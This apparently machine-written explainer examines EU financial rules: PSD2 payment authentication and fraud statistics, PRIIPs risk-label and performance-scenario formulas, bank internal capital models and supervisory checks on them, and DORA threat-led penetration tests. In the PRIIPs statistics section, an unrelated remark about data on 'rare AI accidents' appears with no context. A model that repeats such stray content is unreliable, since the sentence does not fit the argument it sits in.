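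The start date was 14 September 2019, and much of online retail wasn't ready. Banks could upgrade their own systems, but many shops also had to change their checkout software, and the directive regulates payment providers rather than shops. In June 2019 the EBA said it had no power to move a date set in EU law, but accepted that national supervisors could, exceptionally, give providers limited extra time for online card payments if the providers had agreed a plan with them. In October it set the end of this period at 31 December 2020, more than five years after the legislators adopted the directive.

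### What the fraud data can show

The EBA and ECB report that fraudulent payments in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) came to €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than in 2023. This was about 0.002% of the value of all payments. The fraud rate for card payments within the area was twice as high without strong authentication as with it. The rate was three times as high by value for payments to recipients whose provider was outside the area, where the EU duty may not apply.

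The card figures are good evidence that authentication helps, but not of how much it helps. Providers are supposed to exempt the safer payments, which should lower the fraud rate among unauthenticated payments, yet that rate is still higher than the rate among authenticated ones. But the unauthenticated group also includes payments to which no exemption applies. In 2024, 22% of the remote card payments made without strong authentication were initiated by merchants, typically under an agreement the customer had already authenticated. Providers reported another 26% as outside the scope of the duty, a share so high that the EBA and ECB want to know whether providers are applying the rules correctly.

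The data on the fraud-rate exemption are less clear. About 29% of remote card payments without strong authentication used the exemption in 2024. Their fraud rate was between 0.08% and 0.09%, close to the 0.091% for all remote card payments. Providers may have been good at choosing safe payments to exempt, but the same payments might have had far less fraud with authentication. The comparison also favours the exemption, because the 0.091% average includes payments to merchants outside the area, where card fraud is much more common.

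For credit transfers, which move money directly from one account to another, fraud rates were instead higher with strong authentication. Providers tend to apply it to larger and riskier transfers, while many exempt transfers go between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems. The raw comparison therefore doesn't show that authentication causes fraud, and for the same reason the card comparison doesn't measure its benefit.

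Criminals also get around the check by persuading the customer to make the payment, for example by pretending to be the bank. Such deception accounted for 74% of the value of credit-transfer fraud in 2024, up from 65% the year before. Strong authentication offers little protection here, because the customer gives both proofs. It may even leave the victim worse off. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud, and the EBA and ECB suggest that one reason may be that providers treat every authenticated payment as one the customer authorised.

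Comparing fraud before and after the rule would be more informative, but this dataset has full coverage only from 2022, when the extra time had already run out. The ECB (2025) announced the results under a headline that strong authentication "remains effective". In the report's more careful summary, the findings "suggest a beneficial impact", which is about the strongest conclusion the figures support.

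### The law that will replace PSD2

Parliament and Council agreed on new payment laws in November 2025, and the member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 22 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). A Payment Services Regulation will contain the rules on authentication and account access, and a third directive, PSD3, will mainly cover the licensing and supervision of providers. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council adopted its position on both by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. Parliament still has to vote at second reading, so PSD2 and its technical standard remain in force.

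According to the lawyers Zammit and Savona, the agreed text keeps the exemption for low-risk payments, and the EBA will have to update its authentication standards. The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) also makes providers liable if they fail to monitor a payment for fraud and the payer loses money.

The current standard lists five things that a provider's fraud monitoring must take into account, including stolen passwords, known fraud scenarios and signs of malware. Article 83 of the compromise text copies this list into the Regulation itself, where Parliament and Council would normally have to pass an amendment to change it. Arnal criticises moving technical detail in this direction.

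## Investment risk labels: a precise formula that misled buyers

When the EU decided to tell small investors what a product might earn or lose, its agencies had to produce figures about the future, whereas the fraud rates in the payment rules measure past losses. They wrote a formula with coefficients of up to four decimal places. Just over a year after firms began using it, the agencies advised firms to print a warning beside some of the results.

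The duty comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1286/2014* (2014). It covers "packaged retail and insurance-based investment products", or PRIIPs, in which a company stands between the investor and the market. These include investment funds, life insurance policies that invest the premiums, and structured products whose payout depends on an asset or measure such as a share index. The legislators had found that people often bought such products without understanding the risks and costs.

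The company that makes the product must publish a key information document of no more than three A4 pages. The document must be "accurate, fair, clear and not misleading", and it must contain a summary risk indicator and "appropriate performance scenarios". An investor who loses money by relying on a misleading document can claim damages.

The regulation doesn't specify how to calculate the indicator or the scenarios. It required the three ESAs to jointly draft the method by 31 March 2015, four months after the legislators adopted the law. According to the explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2017), the ESAs did not consult on a draft standard until November 2015, and they submitted it on 6 April 2016, a year late. Meanwhile, the Commission had tested different layouts on consumers. A simple scale that combined all the risks worked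 best, and many people struggled with more complex displays of performance, including graphs.

### From a price history to a risk class

The method is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/653* (2017). Its risk score mainly measures how much a product's price moves.

For a simple product with daily prices, the firm takes the daily returns of the past five years and calculates three statistics. The volatility σ is their standard deviation. The skew μ₁ is negative if the extreme days are mostly falls. The excess kurtosis μ₂ shows how much more common extreme days are than in a bell curve. N is the number of trading days in the period for which the firm recommends holding the product. From these the firm estimates the value-at-risk (VaR), the result that the product should beat in 97.5% of cases. The consolidated text from the European Commission (2022) gives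 this formula:

VaR = σ√N × (−1.96 + 0.474 μ₁/√N − 0.0687 μ₂/N + 0.146 μ₁²/N) − 0.5 σ²N

In a bell curve, the worst 2.5% of results lie more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average. The other terms in the bracket correct for skew and extreme days.

Suppose a product tracks a share index. Its daily volatility is 1%, its skew −0.5 and its excess kurtosis 5, and the firm recommends holding it for four years of 256 trading days. N is then 1,024 and √N is 32:

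VaR = 0.32 × (−1.96 − 0.0074 − 0.0003 + 0.00004) − 0.0512 = −0.681

This is a logarithmic return. In euros, it means that someone who invests €10,000 has a 2.5% chance of ending up with less than about €5,060.

The firm next converts the VaR into a yearly figure, so that buyers can compare products with different holding periods. It looks for the constant yearly volatility that would produce the same VaR if returns followed a bell curve. Solving that equation gives the VaR-equivalent volatility (VEV), where T is the holding period in years:

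VEV = (√(3.842 − 2 × VaR) − 1.96) / √T = (√5.204 − 1.96) / 2 = 0.161

A VEV of 16.1% puts the product in class 4.

| Class | VEV | Wording on the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.5% | lowest |
| 2 | 0.5% to 5% | low |
| 3 | 5% to 12% | medium-low |
| 4 | 12% to 20% | medium |
| 5 | 20% to 30% | medium-high |
| 6 | 30% to 80% | second-highest |
| 7 | above 80% | highest |

The corrections for skew and extreme days hardly matter in this example, since without them the VEV would be 16.0%. The class boundaries matter more, because a product at 12.1% gets the same label as one at 19.9%, and one product in class 6 can be more than twice as volatile as another. The European Commission had to correct the conversion formula after publishing it.

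If investors can lose more than they put in, the product goes into class 7 without the calculation. For other products, the firm also scores the risk that whoever owes the investor money will fail to pay. This credit score can raise the final number but never lower it.

The label's standard wording describes the score as showing "how likely it is that the product will lose money". The score is a poor guide to this for rarely traded investments, because their prices seldom move and there is little volatility to measure. In its *PRIIPs Call for Input Feedback Statement* (2019), the UK's FCA was particularly worried about venture capital trusts, which invest in small young companies. The method could give these trusts a significantly lower risk rating than either the FCA or the industry thought appropriate.

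### Parliament's veto

The scenarios caused more trouble than the score. The Commission adopted the ESAs' draft rules on 30 June 2016, six months before the law was due to apply, and Parliament then vetoed them.

The economic affairs committee voted against the standard by 55 to 0, with 3 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *ECON committee unanimously rejects Commission's investor protection proposals*, the Green member Sven Giegold argued that the formulas would make performance look far better than it was likely to be. Gabriel Bernardino, who chaired EIOPA, defended the text as a "balanced technical compromise", and the committee's chairman, Roberto Gualtieri, replied that a compromise should also work.

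On 14 September the full Parliament agreed with the committee by 602 votes to 4, with 12 abstentions. In its resolution, summarised in its *Presentation, content, review and revision of key information documents* (2016), Parliament objected that for some products, including ones that had regularly made losses over the recommended minimum holding period, even the adverse scenario did not show that investors could lose money. It concluded that a key information document with such a scenario could not be "accurate, fair, clear and not misleading".

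The Council of the EU (2016) recorded that 19 national delegations also intended to object. They represented 59.49% of the EU's population, short of the 65% that a qualified majority requires.

The investors' federation BETTER FINANCE (2016) supported the veto, mainly because the draft had dropped information on a product's past performance. The fund industry's association, EFAMA (2016), and the insurers' association, quoted by EUbusiness (2016), also welcomed the vote. The result is therefore hard to read as a verdict on one particular formula.

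Parliament had also asked for a later start so that firms would not have to comply with the law before they knew the method. The Commission had been prepared to let that happen as a "second best option". In the Council of the EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 30.6.2016* (2016), 24 member states asked for a twelve-month delay. The legislators agreed to move the start from 31 December 2016 to 1 January 2018. The European Parliament's *Key information documents for packaged retail and insurance-based investment products (PRIIPs)* records a vote of 561 to 9 for the change, with 75 abstentions. European Investors had called the prospect of a delay "a real slap in the face for investor protection" in *EP rejects technical rules on KID for PRIIPs* (2016).

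The Commission sent the ESAs its proposed changes in November 2016. The three agencies could answer only if all their boards agreed. EIOPA's board, on which the national insurance and pension supervisors sit, did not reach the necessary majority. Its members disagreed about matters such as the credit risk of insurers.

In the *ESAs' response to the intention of the European Commission* (2016), the three chairs of the European Supervisory Authorities doubted that anyone would believe a "moderate" scenario that showed no growth, or a loss after costs, as the Commission's version could. They preferred their own method, which used the returns of the past five years, though they saw drawbacks in it. The final standard of March 2017 kept the five-year history and also required a stress scenario, meant to show heavy losses that the "unfavourable" scenario left out.

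### Five good years

Unlike the risk formula, the scenarios include the product's average past return. The model projects the growth of the last five years forward to produce a range of results. The unfavourable scenario is the 10th percentile of that range, the moderate one the 50th and the favourable one the 90th.

The index product would be in risk class 4 whether its price had been flat for five years or had risen by 15% a year with the same daily swings. For €10,000 invested over four years, the moderate scenario before costs would be about €9,500 if the price had been flat, because the formula makes a deduction for volatility, and about €16,600 if it had risen. With the rising price, even the unfavourable scenario would show the investment growing to about €11,000.

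When firms published the first documents in January 2018, share and bond markets had been rising for years. The FCA's *Statement on communications in relation to PRIIPs* at first mentioned concern about "a minority" of products. By September 2018, the Financial Services Consumer Panel (2018), which advises the FCA on behalf of consumers, thought the figures looked too optimistic for a majority of them. BETTER FINANCE (2018) called the scenarios "excessively optimistic" and pointed out that it had warned the legislators. In February 2019, the FCA published the 103 responses to its call for evidence. Respondents described misleading scenarios in almost every asset class and agreed that the reliance on past performance was to blame. These complaints concern what the documents showed, not how many people bought a product because of it.

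The law prohibited firms from issuing a misleading document, but the standard prescribed the calculation, and a firm's marketing could not contradict the result. The FCA let worried firms add an explanation. The ESAs disliked some of these explanations because they contradicted the rest of the document.

In November 2018 the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) consulted on a quick repair. Most of the 98 respondents preferred to wait for a full review, and the ESAs dropped the plan. Their *Joint ESA supervisory statement concerning the performance scenarios in the PRIIPs KID* (2019) instead recommended a warning that nobody can accurately predict markets and that actual returns could be lower. Some respondents had already told the ESAs that small investors rarely heed such warnings.

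Ordinary EU investment funds, known as UCITS, were exempt during these years and kept using an older document that showed past performance, which limited the damage.

### The deadlock of 2020

The ESAs completed a revised standard in mid-2020. The boards of the EBA and ESMA adopted it, but EIOPA's board again fell short of a qualified majority, so the agencies could not submit the draft. According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Outcome of ESA review of the PRIIPs Delegated Regulation* (2020), the members who withheld support generally thought it wrong to revise part of the standard before the whole law had been reviewed. Several also wanted funds to show a graph of past performance in the key information document, whereas the draft put it in a separate publication.

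The three chairs wanted the graph in the document too. But the draft report from the European Supervisory Authorities (2020) notes an argument that Parliament and Council had meant scenarios to replace past performance, and it recommended changing the Level 1 law. The agencies therefore did not think they could settle part of the dispute in a technical standard.

In December 2020 the Commission asked the ESAs to submit the draft within six weeks and described how broad its coming review of the law would be. This persuaded EIOPA's board to support the draft, as the ESAs' three chairs, Maijoor, Bernardino and Campa (2021), told the Commission on 3 February 2021. The Commission adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2268* (2021) that September, and firms have had to use the new method since 1 January 2023. For most funds, the scenarios now show the worst, middle and best results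 over at least the last ten years. When the new method became mandatory, buyers of other products had been receiving documents based on the first method for five years.

Arnal cites these repeated changes as an example of regulating "by numerical detail rather than by principle", and notes that each change forces firms to redesign their documents. The law did contain a principle, but firms had to apply the formula even where they thought the result violated that principle.

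The Commission proposed further changes on 24 May 2023 as part of a wider reform of retail investment rules. *The PRIIPs Regulation ((EU) No 1286/2014)* shows them marked up in the text of the law. According to EUR-Lex, the current version of the regulation dates from January 2024 and that of the standard from January 2023, so the document still contains both a risk score and scenarios.

### Bad design or an impossible request?

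One explanation for the failure is that the ESAs designed the method badly. They based it on a short historical period despite critics' warnings. Gutmann (2018), in *Performance Abschaetzung fuer Kleinanleger*, a thesis at the Technical University of Vienna, simulated how the method would have behaved in the past. In the simulation, the scenarios gave little information about holding periods of a year or more and could vary widely.

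The other explanation is that the law required a number nobody could supply. The standard's recitals describe estimates of returns as "difficult to produce and understand", and a footnote to the 2019 warning says that future outcomes are "impossible to predict". The Investment Association (2020), which represents UK fund managers, argued that no single formula could forecast performance for every product.

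The alternatives also had serious faults, as responses in the European Supervisory Authorities' *Final Report following joint consultation paper concerning amendments to the PRIIPs KID* (2019) show. If the scenarios assume that every product earns the risk-free interest rate, they can't distinguish shares from bonds. Most respondents expected little improvement from using a longer period of past data. Past performance figures are at least factual, but they can tempt people to buy after prices have risen, and they make the market look better than it was because failed products disappear from the record.

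Simple statistics support this second explanation, at least for the scenarios. Five years of daily prices contain about 1,280 observations, enough to estimate the index product's volatility to within a few per cent of its value. The average return is harder to estimate because its precision depends on the number of years covered. With a yearly volatility of 16%, the standard error of the average yearly return over five years is 16/√5, or about 7 percentage points. A product that gained 15% a year might easily have a true average of 8% or 22%. Reducing the error to 2 points would take 64 years of data from a market that never changed, and data on rare AI accidents are even scarcer.

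No formula could have fixed that, but the law required "appropriate performance scenarios", not a forecast. The ESAs chose to express these as percentiles of a predicted range. For options and futures traded on an exchange, the same standard requires only a graph of the profit or loss at each possible price, without indicating which price is likely. The Commission's tests suggest that many buyers would find such a graph hard to read. A small table could have given them the same information for a few fixed cases, such as a market that falls by 30%, stays flat or rises by 30%. Buyers could not have learned what return to expect from the table, but they couldn't learn that from the moderate scenario either. Some respondents wanted the moderate scenario removed because investors took it for the most likely result. After Brexit, the FCA went further and proposed removing all the scenarios from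 the UK document, as Sheen reported in *FCA to ditch performance scenarios from PRIIPs KIDs in rules shake-up*.

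## Bank capital models: supervising firms that measure their own risk

Every firm that sold a packaged investment product had to use the ESAs' formulas, even when the formulas plainly didn't suit it. Large banks have much more freedom. With their supervisor's approval, they may use their own statistical models, called internal models, to estimate how often borrowers will default and how much the bank will lose when they do. The results help determine how much capital the bank must have, so a bank that reports less risk can operate with less capital.

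Capital is money, mainly from shareholders, that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The law sets a minimum because banks tend to want less capital than would be good for everyone else, since deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout protect the people who lend to them.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards the EU turns into law, set the first international minimum for bank capital. This standard sorted loans into a few broad categories and treated nearly all companies alike, so a bank could lend to a riskier company at a higher interest rate without needing more capital. The Committee's second standard, Basel II, which German banks began to apply in 2007, tied the capital requirement to the risk of each loan. It let banks estimate that risk themselves, since they have years of records on their own borrowers. Only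 the largest banks did so, because the systems are expensive. Many of these banks have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, according to *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021).

### How an estimate becomes a capital requirement

Suppose a bank has lent €1 billion to mid-sized companies without external credit ratings, and the loans have two and a half years left to run. The bank estimates three quantities:

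- The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. A borrower is in default if a significant payment is more than 90 days late, or if the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely.
- The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the bank will not recover, even after selling any collateral.
- The exposure at default is what the borrower will owe at that point, including any credit line it is likely to draw on first.

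With a PD of 1%, an LGD of 40% and an exposure of €1 billion, the bank should expect to lose €4 million a year. It can cover that from the interest it charges. Capital is for much worse years, and the law contains a formula for a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand:

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × m

K is the capital required for each euro lent. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G its inverse. R expresses how strongly borrowers tend to default together, and m adjusts for the remaining term of the loans. The law derives both from the PD and the term, and here R is 0.19 and m is 1.26. The N term comes to 0.14, which means that 14% of the borrowers default in the very bad year instead of the usual 1%:

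K = 0.40 × (0.14 − 0.01) × 1.26 = 0.066

The bank therefore needs about €66 million in capital. Supervisors usually express this requirement through risk-weighted assets, which are set so that the required capital equals 8% of them. The next table shows what happens if the bank reports lower estimates for the same loans.

| Bank's estimates | Expected yearly loss | Risk-weighted assets | Required capital |
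|---|---|---|---|
| PD 1%, LGD 40% | €4 million | €821 million | €66 million |
| PD 0.5%, LGD 40% | €2 million | €619 million | €50 million |
| PD 0.5%, LGD 30% | €1.5 million | €464 million | €37 million |

Halving the PD lowers the requirement by a quarter, and lowering the LGD reduces it in direct proportion. If the first row is correct and the bank reports the third, it holds 43% less capital against these loans than the formula is meant to require. Supervisors and the bank itself may not notice the shortfall for years, because most years do not bring severe losses.

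### What supervisors must check

Article 144 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013) allows a supervisor to approve a bank's models only if the bank's rating systems are "sound and implemented with integrity". The systems must produce "accurate and consistent quantitative estimates of risk", and the bank must use them in its own lending decisions. The regulation requires a regulatory technical standard (RTS) to specify how supervisors should check these requirements.

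That standard is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/439* (2022). Unlike RTS 6, it is addressed to supervisors rather than firms. It requires them to verify, among other things, that:

- the documentation is detailed enough for an outsider to understand the reasoning behind the model and replicate its development;
- the staff who validate a model are adequately independent of the unit that built it, and an outside company that helped to develop a model does not also validate it;
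- the bank has used the rating system in its own risk management for at least three years before relying on it for capital;
- PD estimates rest on the long-run average of yearly default rates, so that a few good years don't make borrowers look safe;
- the bank checks its estimates against actual outcomes at least once a year;
- someone independent of the lending staff approves any manual change to a rating, because people who sell loans are "typically inclined to assign better ratings".

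Where data or methods are poor, the bank must add a margin of conservatism, which makes its estimate more cautious. The Commission specifies that adding this margin does not replace fixing the model. The margin is useful because it gives banks a financial reason to improve their data. A bank with five years of patchy records has to assume more risk than one with twenty years of good records. But the rules require only a "sufficient" margin, so the supervisor still has to judge its size.

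Guidelines fill part of that gap. In 2017 the EBA issued guidelines on estimating PD and LGD. They divide the margin into parts for faulty data and methods, for changes in things like lending standards, and for ordinary statistical error, and the bank has to quantify each part. The ECB, which has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014, also publishes a guide to internal models. The guide isn't binding, but it describes how the ECB interprets the law when it inspects a model, so a bank that wants approval has good reason to follow it.

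The standard guides inspectors' judgment more than it sets a pass mark, and it does not replace them. The EBA and the Commission both accepted that supervisors need discretion, because models differ too much for a single checklist.

### Why the standard took almost nine years

| Date | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2013 | Parliament and Council adopt the regulation | |
| 12 November 2014 | EBA publishes its consultation | |
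| 21 July 2016 | EBA submits its draft | 31 December 2014 |
| 29 July 2020 | Commission tells the EBA it wants changes | Three months |
| 14 December 2020 | EBA replies | Six weeks |
| 20 October 2021 | Commission adopts the standard | None |
| 28 January 2022 | Parliament ends its scrutiny without objecting | Three months, extendable |
| 18 March 2022 | EU publishes the standard | |

The EBA's part of the delay, almost nineteen months, is the easier one to understand. In December 2015 its chairman, Andrea Enria, asked the Commission for more time on many other standards, several of them about internal models. His letter, *Request for revised deadlines in the Capital Requirements Regulation* (European Banking Authority, 2015), mentions "persistent resource shortages". Enria also wrote that European experts had found it difficult to agree on how to estimate LGD in an economic downturn. The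 Basel Committee was discussing whether to restrict internal models, and the EBA thought it counterproductive to make banks build models that a new global standard might soon rule out. The letter doesn't discuss the standard on assessing credit models, but the same experts were working on closely related questions.

The four years at the Commission are harder to explain. Waiting for the Basel Committee to complete its reform in December 2017 might account for the first seventeen months. The Commission and the European Banking Authority (EBA) also disagreed, but on fairly narrow points. According to the EBA's opinion (2020), the Commission thought that the draft set only minimum criteria and wanted supervisors to use more uniform methods. The EBA objected that this would prevent supervisors from using a well-tested method that the text did not mention, or from developing a new one. The EBA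 also found drafting errors. For example, by deleting the word "relevant", the Commission had seemingly required all of a bank's staff to identify defaults consistently, including those whose work did not involve defaults. The published standard lets supervisors use other suitable methods, as the EBA wanted.

In the meantime, supervisors had guidelines written in 2006 by the committee of supervisors that preceded the EBA. The EBA's *Final Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2016) explains that the new standard would replace parts of these guidelines. But the EBA had found that supervisors in different countries assessed models differently, so it wanted a binding method. The corresponding standard for models of market risk, the risk of losses from changing prices, took even longer, and the Commission adopted it only in March 2024.

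### The same borrowers, different estimates

One bank may have a lower average risk figure than another because its customers are safer, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether either is wrong. To separate the effect of the models from that of the customers, the Basel Committee asked 32 large international banks to estimate the risk of the same portfolio of governments, banks and companies. It also used supervisory data from more than 100 major banks.

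The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) attributes most of the variation in banks' average risk weights to differences in what the banks owned. On the common portfolio, the banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk but disagreed on how risky those borrowers were. For some outliers, the difference was enough to move a 10% capital ratio to 8% or 12%, although most banks were much closer together. Estimates varied least for companies and most for governments.

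A shortage of data could explain that pattern at least as well as manipulation. Governments and large banks rarely default, so there is little data for estimating their risk, even honestly. The exercise also couldn't show which banks were right, because it compared their estimates with each other and not with what later happened to the borrowers. An earlier exercise on trading risk, which the Basel Committee (2013) published that January, gave 15 banks hypothetical portfolios and had the same limitation.

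### German loans before and after approval

Behn, Haselmann and Vig could compare banks' estimates with outcomes, using the German central bank's records of individual loans up to 2012. They also made use of the gradual introduction of internal models. Supervisors approved each bank's models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans under approved models and others still awaiting approval. The bank estimated probabilities of default for both groups, but only the estimates for the first group affected its capital requirement.

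A company often borrows from more than one bank, and one bank's estimate of its risk may count towards that bank's capital requirement while another's does not yet. Both banks are estimating the chance that the company will default in the next year, which does not depend on the terms of either loan. On average, the estimates that counted were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't. The study calculates that this reduces a bank's capital requirement for a loan to a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%.

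Approved models also underestimated actual defaults. An earlier version of the paper by Behn and colleagues puts the gap at 0.5 to 1 percentage points, which is large compared with the median probability of default of 0.38%. A rough calculation in the later version suggests that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, or 76% more, if they had used actual default rates. Estimates that had no effect on capital did not show this underestimation.

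Several further results suggest that incentives caused the underestimation. It was worse at banks that were short of capital and at banks whose business was mainly lending. It was worse for apparently safe borrowers, where a small cut in the PD saves the most capital. It was also worse where banks had more discretion because they estimated the LGD as well as the PD. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under approved models, which suggests they did not believe those loans were safer.

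When a bank moved an existing loan into an approved portfolio, its PD did not change significantly, so staff were apparently not lowering the estimates for old loans. The problem was concentrated in new loans. Banks underestimated 2010 defaults by about 1 percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Loan officers may, for example, leave out unfavourable information about a borrower that is not in any database, and a supervisor who examines the model would probably never discover the omission.

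The study covers one country in the first years of a new system, including a deep recession. PDs should reflect a long-run average, so actual defaults ought to exceed them in a bad year, which makes the €34.7 billion figure less certain. However, the recession can't easily explain the results of comparing two banks that lend to the same company, and the bias appeared in every year of the sample. The bias was detectable because thousands of loans had known outcomes.

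### How good is the banks' defence?

Banks reply that differences between their models partly reflect real differences in risk. The Basel exercise showed that this is true of the overall averages. It is also plausible for LGD, even where two banks lend to the same company, because one may have better collateral or be better at recovering bad debts.

The Basel Committee (2016) later found more support for this defence. Averaged across banks, PDs matched actual default rates reasonably well. PDs at individual banks deviated much more, which the Committee attributed partly to local circumstances, since lending to households and small businesses is mostly local. But LGD estimates matched actual losses less well. Practices for estimating exposure at default varied widely among 37 banks, and some estimates lacked empirical support.

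Some variation between banks' models is legitimate, but that defence is weakest against the German study. Two banks lending to the same company are estimating the same probability that it will default next year, so their estimates can differ because of information or method but not because the company is safer at one bank. Differences in information and method alone would not make estimates lower wherever a lower estimate reduces the bank's capital requirement, so they don't explain why the errors favoured the banks.

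### The ECB inspects 65 banks

In 2016 the ECB and the national supervisors began a targeted review of internal models (TRIM) to check whether the largest banks' models complied with the law, and whether differences in the models' results reflected only differences in risk. It was the largest project ECB Banking Supervision had undertaken, and teams spent three years on site.

Between 2017 and 2019 the ECB carried out 200 inspections at 65 banks. The ECB (2021) reports more than 5,000 findings, about 25 per inspection, and estimates that around a third had a material effect, for instance on capital requirements. Banks could keep using their models, sometimes under conditions, but the ECB issued binding orders to correct the faults by fixed deadlines.

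The corrections raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models examined. At the 8% minimum, that requires €22 billion of extra capital. The average ratio of the banks' best-quality capital to their risk-weighted assets fell by 0.71 percentage points, according to *ECB's models review heaped €275bn of extra RWAs on banks*. One problem was that banks had underestimated losses after a default, according to Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021).

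If the banks' errors had been random, corrections in both directions should roughly have cancelled out, so the increase is consistent with the German study. But a supervisor who finds poor data can demand a margin of conservatism, which only ever raises the requirement. Part of the 12% may therefore reflect uncertainty about the data rather than original estimates that were too low.

All of these models had needed a supervisor's approval. The review suggests that approval and routine supervision had missed a great deal that teams of inspectors could find with enough time on site. The review ended in April 2021, eleven months before the EU published its standard on how to carry out such inspections.

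### Benchmarking and the output floor

EU law has two checks for errors that inspectors miss. The first is a yearly comparison, similar to the Basel exercise, in which banks with approved models report their results for common portfolios and the EBA compares them. Under the benchmarking rules, supervisors use the EBA's report to decide which banks' models need "particular attention". If a bank's capital requirement is too low and real differences in risk don't explain it, the supervisor must act, but without pushing every bank towards the same method, because identical models would share the same mistakes.

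Benchmarking is good at finding a bank that differs from its peers, but it is much less useful when most banks err in the same direction, because a bank that shares the error then looks normal. Supervisors can also compute benchmarks from the standardised approach, which banks without approved models use and which has risk weights fixed in law.

The second backstop, the output floor, turns that comparison into a limit. Under the Basel framework, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its own models and again with the standardised approach. It then uses the higher of the first figure and 72.5% of the second.

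In the example, the standardised risk weight for companies without a credit rating is 100%, so the €1 billion portfolio has standardised risk-weighted assets of €1 billion and a floor of €725 million. If this were the bank's whole business, it would need at least €58 million of capital. The first row of the table already requires €66 million, so the floor wouldn't change it. The floor would raise the requirement in the second row from €50 million to €58 million and in the third from €37 million to €58 million. It would therefore limit how far an error in the model could reduce required capital, even if the supervisor didn't find the error.

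The floor can require a bank with truly safe borrowers to hold more capital than their risk justifies, and once it applies, making the loans safer no longer reduces the requirement. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, cautious estimates in one portfolio can also offset optimistic ones in another. *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025) favours going further towards simple rules such as a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets regardless of risk. A leverage ratio would leave banks much less to manipulate, but used alone it would bring back the old problem that a risky loan needs no more capital than a safe one.

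The European Union (2024) put the floor into law with Regulation 2024/1623 and is phasing it in. The floor began at 50% in 2025, is 55% in 2026, and rises to 60% in 2027, 65% in 2028, 70% in 2029 and 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2029, a bank may cap the resulting increase in its risk-weighted assets at 25%.

Under another concession, which lasts until the end of 2032, a bank calculating the floor may give companies without a credit rating a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% if it estimates their PD at no more than 0.5%. Lawmakers allowed this because most European companies have no external rating, and a weight of 100% would be harsh for the safe ones. But the PD comes from the bank's own model. In the example, a bank that lowers its estimate from 1% to 0.5% also lowers its floor, from €725 million to €471 million at the full 72.5%. In 2030 the floor would therefore raise the requirement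 in the third row by less than €1 million, instead of €21 million.

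## Cyber-resilience in finance: how the EU specified attack tests on live systems

A bank that underestimates the risk of its loans will eventually see more defaults than it predicted. Its cyber defences are harder to check against experience. If nobody has broken in, the defences may be good, or no capable attacker may have tried. EU law therefore requires the most important financial firms to hire testers to attack the live systems they run their business on. The testers spend at least twelve weeks trying to break in, and the staff who defend those systems don't know it is a test.

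The duty comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which Parliament and Council adopted in December 2022 and which has applied since 17 January 2025. According to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, it requires banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies to withstand, respond to and recover from disruptions to their information and communication technology (ICT). Its main duties, in the text on EUR-Lex, are these:

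- A firm must have a framework for managing its technology risks.
- It must report major incidents to its supervisor, at first briefly and later with an analysis of the cause. If an incident affects clients' financial interests, it must tell them without undue delay.
- It must test all systems behind its critical or important functions at least once a year, using testers who are independent.
- It must keep a register of its contracts with outside technology suppliers, and plan how to leave a supplier of critical services without disrupting its business. It remains fully responsible for whatever it outsources.

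Parliament and Council left much of the detail to technical standards, which the ESAs had to draft by January or July 2024.

### Who must be attacked, and who may know

The attack is formally called a threat-led penetration test. An ordinary penetration test often looks for weaknesses in a single system, while a threat-led test imitates the attackers most likely to target a particular firm, who may deceive its staff as well as exploit its software. Articles 26 and 27 of DORA set the basic terms, and the RTS, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), contains the procedure.

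National authorities, or the ECB for the largest banks, decide which firms must test. They start from a list of systemically important banks, clearing houses, securities depositories, the largest trading venues and insurers, and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority may exempt a listed firm if the firm's importance or technology risk doesn't justify a test, and it may add other kinds of firms. A firm must repeat the test at least every three years, unless its supervisor asks for a different interval.

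A small "control team" inside the firm runs the test. Its leader must be senior enough to make decisions and able to reach the board. Apart from this team, only top management, the testers, the company that supplies the threat intelligence and the authority may know about the test, and where possible they refer to it by a code name. The defenders, known as the blue team, must not know, because they would be more alert than usual.

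At least two officials from the authority follow each test. The Commission strongly encourages authorities to keep these officials from supervising the firm during the test, since a firm that expects punishment for its weaknesses has less reason to look for them.

### From scoping to repair

The firm proposes which critical or important functions the testers will attack. It must list all such functions in a document and explain why it has left any out of the test, and both its top management and the authority must approve the document. For each function in the test, the firm also sets "flags", the targets that the testers try to reach. For a payment system, a flag might be the ability to change the payee of a transfer.

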